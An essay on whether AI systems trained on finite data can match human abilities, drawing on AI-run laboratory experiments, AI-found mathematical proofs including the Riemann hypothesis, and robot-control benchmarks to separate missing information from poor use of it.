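AI systems have designed and carried out experiments since before language models existed. In *The Automation of Science* (2009), Ross King and colleagues described Adam, a robot that formed hypotheses about which yeast genes produce certain enzymes, chose experiments to test them, grew the yeast and interpreted the results. The researchers then confirmed its conclusions by hand. The robot of Akbulut and colleagues altered a toy hockey stick in simulation to find out which features mattered, which is similar to how the Wrights tested wing shapes.

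In 2023 Daniil Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment in a system called Coscientist. When they asked for two well-known types of chemical reaction, it looked up the procedures, chose the ingredients, and wrote the code that controlled the instruments. When one command failed, it read the documentation and corrected the code. These cases refute the claim that machines can't intervene in the world to get new data. They are weaker evidence that machines can form new theories, because Adam's designers had supplied a model of yeast metabolism and Coscientist was repeating known chemistry.

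Checking the results can be harder than producing them. In the same year, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported that a robotic laboratory had made 41 new materials in 17 days. Other chemists re-examined the data and concluded that none of the materials was new. They attributed the mistake partly to software that had misinterpreted the laboratory's X-ray measurements.

Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, divide what is still missing into two gaps. The *vocabulary gap* is the difficulty of inventing concepts instead of recombining existing ones. By their definition, a new concept must make up for the length of its own statement by shortening the solutions to a whole family of problems, and it must make it possible to solve some problems that were out of reach before. A system with time to test $2^{40}$ programs, about a trillion, will almost certainly miss a 50-bit solution,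 but it can easily find the solution if a new concept shortens it to 30 bits.

Cao and Yang cite analyses which found that research ideas from language models are narrow and mostly combine existing ones. They also ask whether a model with no exposure to mathematics would form the concept of number after seeing five apples, seven chairs and three people, and say that no current system does this. They report no experiment, and some evidence points the other way. Khaled Nasr and colleagues (2019) found units that respond to particular numbers of dots in a network trained only to recognise objects, though this is still far from a concept that a system keeps and reuses on purpose. Cao and Yang acknowledge that DreamCoder, a program that writes programs, comes close to having such concepts. It turns fragments that recur in its solutions into named functions and uses them in later problems, but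 only within a formal language and on tasks that people have set.

The *verifier gap* is the difficulty of judging whether a new concept is worth keeping. Cao and Yang observe that AI has made discoveries fastest where results can be checked quickly and with few resources, as in code and mathematics. A drug may need years of trials, but researchers know in advance what would count as success. Concepts such as entropy are harder to judge, because their value became clear through theories and technologies that nobody could have described before the concepts existed.

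By this standard, powered flight was one of the easier cases. Anyone could see whether the machine stayed in the air, and with the wind tunnel most of the checking took little effort. The Wrights needed a good theory and careful measurements, but they didn't need a new definition of success. Felin and Holweg's example is therefore largely on the side of the verifier gap where Cao and Yang expect machines to do well once feedback is fast enough.

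People don't close the harder part of the gap on their own either. Cao and Yang suggest that science closes it by letting many researchers follow their curiosity, so that seemingly useless ideas survive until someone finds a use for them. They propose that populations of AI agents could do the same, though someone would have to decide how long to keep supporting ideas that have shown no results.

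## What the argument shows about the capabilities of AI

A visitor with a railway timetable knows far less about a town than someone who has lived there for 40 years, yet both can say equally well when the next train leaves. But the visitor can only guess which café lets regulars pay at the end of the month. Having less information makes someone worse only at tasks whose right answers depend on the missing information. Let $A$ be the right answer and $D$ everything a system has to go on. The relevant uncertainty is $H(A|D)$, the average entropy of the answer given $D$, which is zero for both people in the train example. The visitor can also add to $D$ during the task by asking at the café.

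Having less information than a person doesn't necessarily mean that an AI system can do less. To show that it can do less, a critic has to name a task that depends on the part of experience missing from the dataset, and explain why the system couldn't get that part while doing the task.

### Three conclusions

People draw three conclusions from the argument. One is that AI will not duplicate a human mind. This is almost certainly true if a duplicate must share all of a particular person's memories and habits, since no dataset records them all. But no person duplicates another in that sense either, and a system can do a job well enough without copying anyone, as Rapaport argued about imperfect models.

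Another conclusion is that AI will not understand or experience things as people do. Guerzhoy reads Bender and Koller's claim that form alone can't teach meaning as a version of this conclusion. On that reading, predicting text is the wrong kind of activity to produce understanding, however good the predictions are.

The remaining conclusion is that AI will be unable to perform some task, such as proving a theorem or loading a dishwasher. This is the only conclusion about capability, and researchers can test it by giving an AI the task.

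Authors don't always make clear which conclusion they mean. In a 2023 essay in *The New York Times*, Noam Chomsky and two co-authors wrote that true intelligence is capable of moral thinking and that ChatGPT is not. Guerzhoy points out that this could mean that a language model can never produce text that looks like the result of moral thinking, or that such text wouldn't count unless moral thinking had produced it. A transcript that looks like the result of moral thinking would refute the first claim but not the second. He thinks the second reading is more charitable, and on that reading the passage is not a prediction about performance.

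### People learn from finite lives too

A 30-year-old's abilities come from a finite genome and 30 years of experience. If learning from finite data ruled out general intelligence, it would rule it out for people too. A surgeon operating this morning can't rely on what she will see next year, even though she is still gaining experience.

The best answer to this objection is that human experience differs in kind. People get it through a body, choose much of it by moving, touching and asking questions, and have evolved to learn from it. These advantages are real but finite, and they have different consequences for AI.

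The appeal to evolution counts against the idea that people succeed because their input is richer. Chomsky and his co-authors say that a child acquires language "speedily from minuscule data". Guerzhoy suggests reading this as the claim that innate structure makes language learnable for people but not for language models. If so, the child's advantage is a better prior, and a machine with a worse prior might make up for it with more data.

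Machines that act can also choose their own inputs. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark places a system in unfamiliar puzzle environments, where it has to learn how things work by trying them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI's model needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the benchmark's organisers caution that closed puzzles with no element of chance don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. Even so, the result shows that machines, as well as people, can explore efficiently.

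A robot has a body, and software can simulate one. In the *nanoG1* project, a neural network learned to make a simulated humanoid with 29 joints walk. It learned by practice alone, without recordings of people walking, in 59 seconds on a single graphics processor. Walking in a simulator is a narrow skill, and real floors are less predictable. But a critic who relies on embodiment now has to argue that machines can't get enough of the right practice, which is a different claim from their data being finite.

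### What evidence each version needs

Guerzhoy's classification separates definite claims from claims that something *may* be uncomputable or intractable. A critic who makes a definite claim has to prove it. A "may be" claim is a conjecture, and so is any conclusion about AI that rests on it. The examples in the table are his.

| Claim about human-level language | Example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
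| No program can produce it | Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem | A proof that people produce something no Turing machine could |
| No program can produce it fast enough | Jerry Fodor's argument that people must solve the frame problem | A proof about the cases people actually face, not just the worst ones |
| No model can learn it from feasible data | LeCun's argument that language models lack a model of the world | A minimum data requirement for human language itself, or failures that persist as data and training grow |
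| Language models can't represent it | The comparison of language models to "stochastic parrots" | A task that no setting of the network's parameters could perform |
| It isn't a computation | Chomsky's remarks on moral thinking | A philosophical argument, since test scores have no bearing on it |

Bender and others introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021 for systems that stitch together pieces of text without regard to meaning. Guerzhoy takes it as a comparison with *n-gram models*, which predict each word only from a fixed number of preceding words. Such a model can't add two numbers of arbitrary length, because the digits it needs may lie too far back. The comparison fails for modern networks, since mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can represent a very wide range of functions. So when a critic says that language models lack some mechanism, Guerzhoy usually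 takes this to mean that they can't learn it.

The argument from the richness of experience belongs in the same category when it is about capability. Its claim is that the data lack something a learner would need. Nobody has proved this for human language. The Ingenia theorem was the most serious attempt, but it covers arbitrary sources of data rather than human behaviour. Guerzhoy thinks someone is more likely to demonstrate a human-level system than to prove first that one is possible. For now, the best evidence is what existing systems can and can't do.

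### The record in mathematics

If a model can do no more than its dataset contains, a model trained on human writing should never solve a problem that no human has solved. Bender and Koller made a milder prediction of this kind, about simple sums, and it failed within a year. By 2026 the stronger prediction had also failed, because a model had solved a problem that no human had.

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among $n$ points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give $n-1$ such pairs, and a square grid gives about $2n$. Erdős showed that a suitably rescaled grid gives $n^{1+C/\log\log n}$ pairs, where $C$ is a constant, and conjectured that no arrangement does essentially better. The extra exponent, $C/\log\log n$, shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows.

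OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of $n$, the model's construction gives at least $n^{1+\delta}$ pairs, with a fixed $\delta$ above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that $\delta$ can be 0.014. This is small, but it stays fixed as $n$ grows, so the new construction gives more pairs than the grid for large enough $n$.

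Erdős's grid is related to the numbers $a+bi$, where $a$ and $b$ are whole numbers and $i$ is the square root of $-1$. The model replaced these with more complicated number systems that have richer symmetries, and used advanced results from number theory to prove that suitable systems exist. Specialists already knew those results but were surprised that they had any connection to distances on a plane. According to OpenAI, the model was general-purpose and had no special training for mathematics. People chose the collection of problems it worked on, and outside mathematicians checked its proof. The blog Computational Complexity (2026) notes that the paper lists OpenAI as its author, with no human co-authors.

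The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how the prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. It consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof. In a statement that IT之家's *Anthropic 数学家 AI 攻克黎曼猜想* (2026) reproduces, they said that several independent checkers had accepted it and that two tools had confirmed it proves exactly the right theorem.

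Alpöge had a larger role in this proof than anyone had in finding the unit distance construction. The blogger thezvi quotes his announcement in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. In it, Alpöge says that he was combining two very different ideas from a simplified setting and that he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the full problem. He says Claude "far outpaced" him after that. The proof is therefore evidence of what a model can contribute when a person guides it, but it doesn't show what the model would have done alone.

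A critic may still say that the models only recombined what people had written. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, told Hindustan Times (*AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026) that an earlier AI proof, of a weaker form of the hypothesis, used many things people had already toyed with. The proof of the full hypothesis looked completely different to him at first glance. Terence Tao had said in a March interview, quoted in Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, that solving the problem would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Finding a new connection is recombination in a sense, but human mathematicians get much of their credit for doing the same.

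These results refute premise 4 if it means that a model can do only what its data contain. They are weaker evidence about the rest of the argument, because a written dataset leaves out less in mathematics than in any other subject. Reasoning models also usually learn from their own attempts, so the results don't show what a model could learn from human writing alone.

The proofs also don't settle whether a model understands anything. The mathematician James Maynard observed that no human yet fully understands the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, according to International Business Times Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A proof checker can confirm that the steps are valid, but not what Claude understood when it found them.

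### The record with robots

The argument's prediction about movement and touch is more reasonable. If models learn mostly from text and pictures, they should do worst at tasks that depend on things people feel but seldom record. Recent test results fit this prediction well.

In November 2026 the firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid with a camera in its head and three-fingered hands. Each model wrote code to direct the robot while separate software kept it balanced, and each had five practice runs per task before the scored attempts. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* (Laurente-Ticong) reports that the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts. All nine models got full marks for walking through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and Astra played a toy piano perfectly. But no model put any laundry into the washing machine,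 and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they placed only five dishes in the rack. Whenever a robot got a box onto a shelf, it pressed the box between its palms without using its fingers.

Longer jobs are harder still. *Robots' Last Exam*, a set of tests published the same month, tested nine models on 16 whole workflows, such as making a drink in a café. Kiến Thức's *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 completed five of them when it controlled free-floating grippers, and that no model completed any when it had to control a robot's body. On single steps with everything already in place, Fable 5.2 completed 46 of 80 (57.5%). At that rate, a system would complete five steps in a row only about 6% of the time, if the steps were independent.

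### Other explanations for the difference

The contrast with mathematics is to be expected if text preserves little of what movement requires. But it doesn't follow that no finite dataset could preserve enough, since networks trained on finite recordings of robots do well at much of what language models do badly. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* examined 42 simulated tasks and found that GPT-6 Astra excelled at those that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to make the largest number, but struggled with precise movements. The best specialised robot models were better at precision but worse when the meaning of the task varied.

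*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) shows the same contrast, with each system good at what its own training covered. When language models controlled a simulated robotic arm directly, the best completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks. A specialised network that turns images and instructions into movements did much better on the same tasks, and it did better alone than with any of the language models supervising it. It failed completely on three new tasks when working alone, but succeeded some of the time with help from the strongest language model.

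This suggests that language models lack training on movement, which is scarce for practical reasons. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, points out that robot data are expensive and that robots don't yet benefit from large-scale pretraining as language models do. It is also easy to overestimate how much data a skill needs. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of household challenges says he had expected inserting a key and spreading peanut butter to require a sense of force. Robots did both using only vision, after people had demonstrated the tasks hundreds of times by remote control.

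Speed is another obstacle unrelated to richness. Berman and colleagues estimate that controlling a legged robot's joints in real time requires about 83 commands a second, while a language model that doesn't stop to reason produces one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. They paused the simulator between commands, so slowness doesn't explain their results, but it does affect real robots. In a separate experiment by Robocurve, Astra used robotic arms to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong reports that new control software, which let Astra send several commands at once, raised its successes from five out of ten attempts to all ten and cut the typical time from 16.6 minutes to four. Ten attempts is a small sample, but the model was the same in both cases, so its training data can't account for the improvement.

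### What theorems about learning can't predict

Critics who predict from general principles that AI will fail are often wrong, but replies based on general principles are similarly weak. For example, Solomonoff's bound applies to a predictor that no computer can run, and it doesn't show whether GPT-6.2 Astra will ever be able to load a washing machine.

Theorems about what networks can represent have the same limitation. The University of Cambridge's *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI* describes a proof that, for some problems, stable and accurate neural networks exist but no algorithm can produce them. The proof doesn't show that any everyday task is one of these problems.

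Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved that no exact method exists for deciding whether machine learning can solve a given problem, as University of Waterloo (2019) reports. Theorists know what is learnable for yes-or-no questions, but the result covers more general kinds of learning. So a defender of AI who relies on an ideal learner also needs evidence about actual systems.

### Telling missing information from poor use of it

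By changing one thing at a time, researchers can find out whether a failing robot lacked information or used it badly.

The simplest test is to supply the information that seems to be missing. Berman and colleagues gave models a compass reading while the models steered a four-legged robot, and performance improved in every configuration tested. For a robotic arm, they added a marker that a model could move over the camera image to get a readout of what was at that point and how far away it was. With the marker, Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Maps showing the distance to everything in view made little difference, although they contained the right kind of information. The models apparently needed the information in a form they could use, so at least part of their difficulty was in using information.

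In a second test, Berman and colleagues removed information by replacing the camera images with descriptions written by another model. By the data processing inequality, a description can't contain more information about the particular scene than the image does. Yet older Claude models did better with the descriptions, so they must have been using the images badly. The model that wrote the descriptions also contributed its general knowledge, which the inequality doesn't cover. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did slightly worse with the descriptions, which suggests that they were getting details from the images that the descriptions left out.

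Researchers can also change how much of its own experience a system keeps. On ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only notes it had chosen to write, and 99.9% when the software also preserved its earlier reasoning, according to ARC Prize. Its training data were the same both times, so the lower score isn't evidence of a gap in them. A system that can't use its recent experience would gain little from an endless supply of it. But a longer record doesn't always help. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of the earlier history from the arm's tasks, only one model did significantly worse, and some did better.

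In some tests, the researchers know that the system has all the information it needs. In one, a model saw a map of a hallway and had to plan all of a robot's movements before the robot started. A few practice runs helped on a short course, but on a longer one neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 ever succeeded, even after 20 practice runs. The map showed the whole route, so the plan didn't require more detailed experience of hallways, although such experience might have taught the models to plan better.

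To test whether a robot's camera shows enough for a task, people can control the robot through the same camera and commands. If they succeed, the camera shows enough, at least for someone with a human upbringing. Human operators inserted keys under these conditions when recording demonstrations. They may have relied on a lifetime of handling keys, but the network that learned from their demonstrations had no such experience and also succeeded.

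To test the argument about datasets, researchers could train copies of one network on text alone, on text plus recordings of movement, and on text plus the same amount of extra text. They would train each copy with several amounts of computation, then test them all on tasks such as loading a dishwasher. If only the copies trained with recordings succeed, the text probably lacked something that the recordings supplied. If the copies trained only on text catch up when given more computation, the text contained the information but the smaller training runs failed to extract it. Critics who think that no finite dataset is enough should expect all the copies to level off well below human performance, however many recordings the researchers add and whatever sensors they use.
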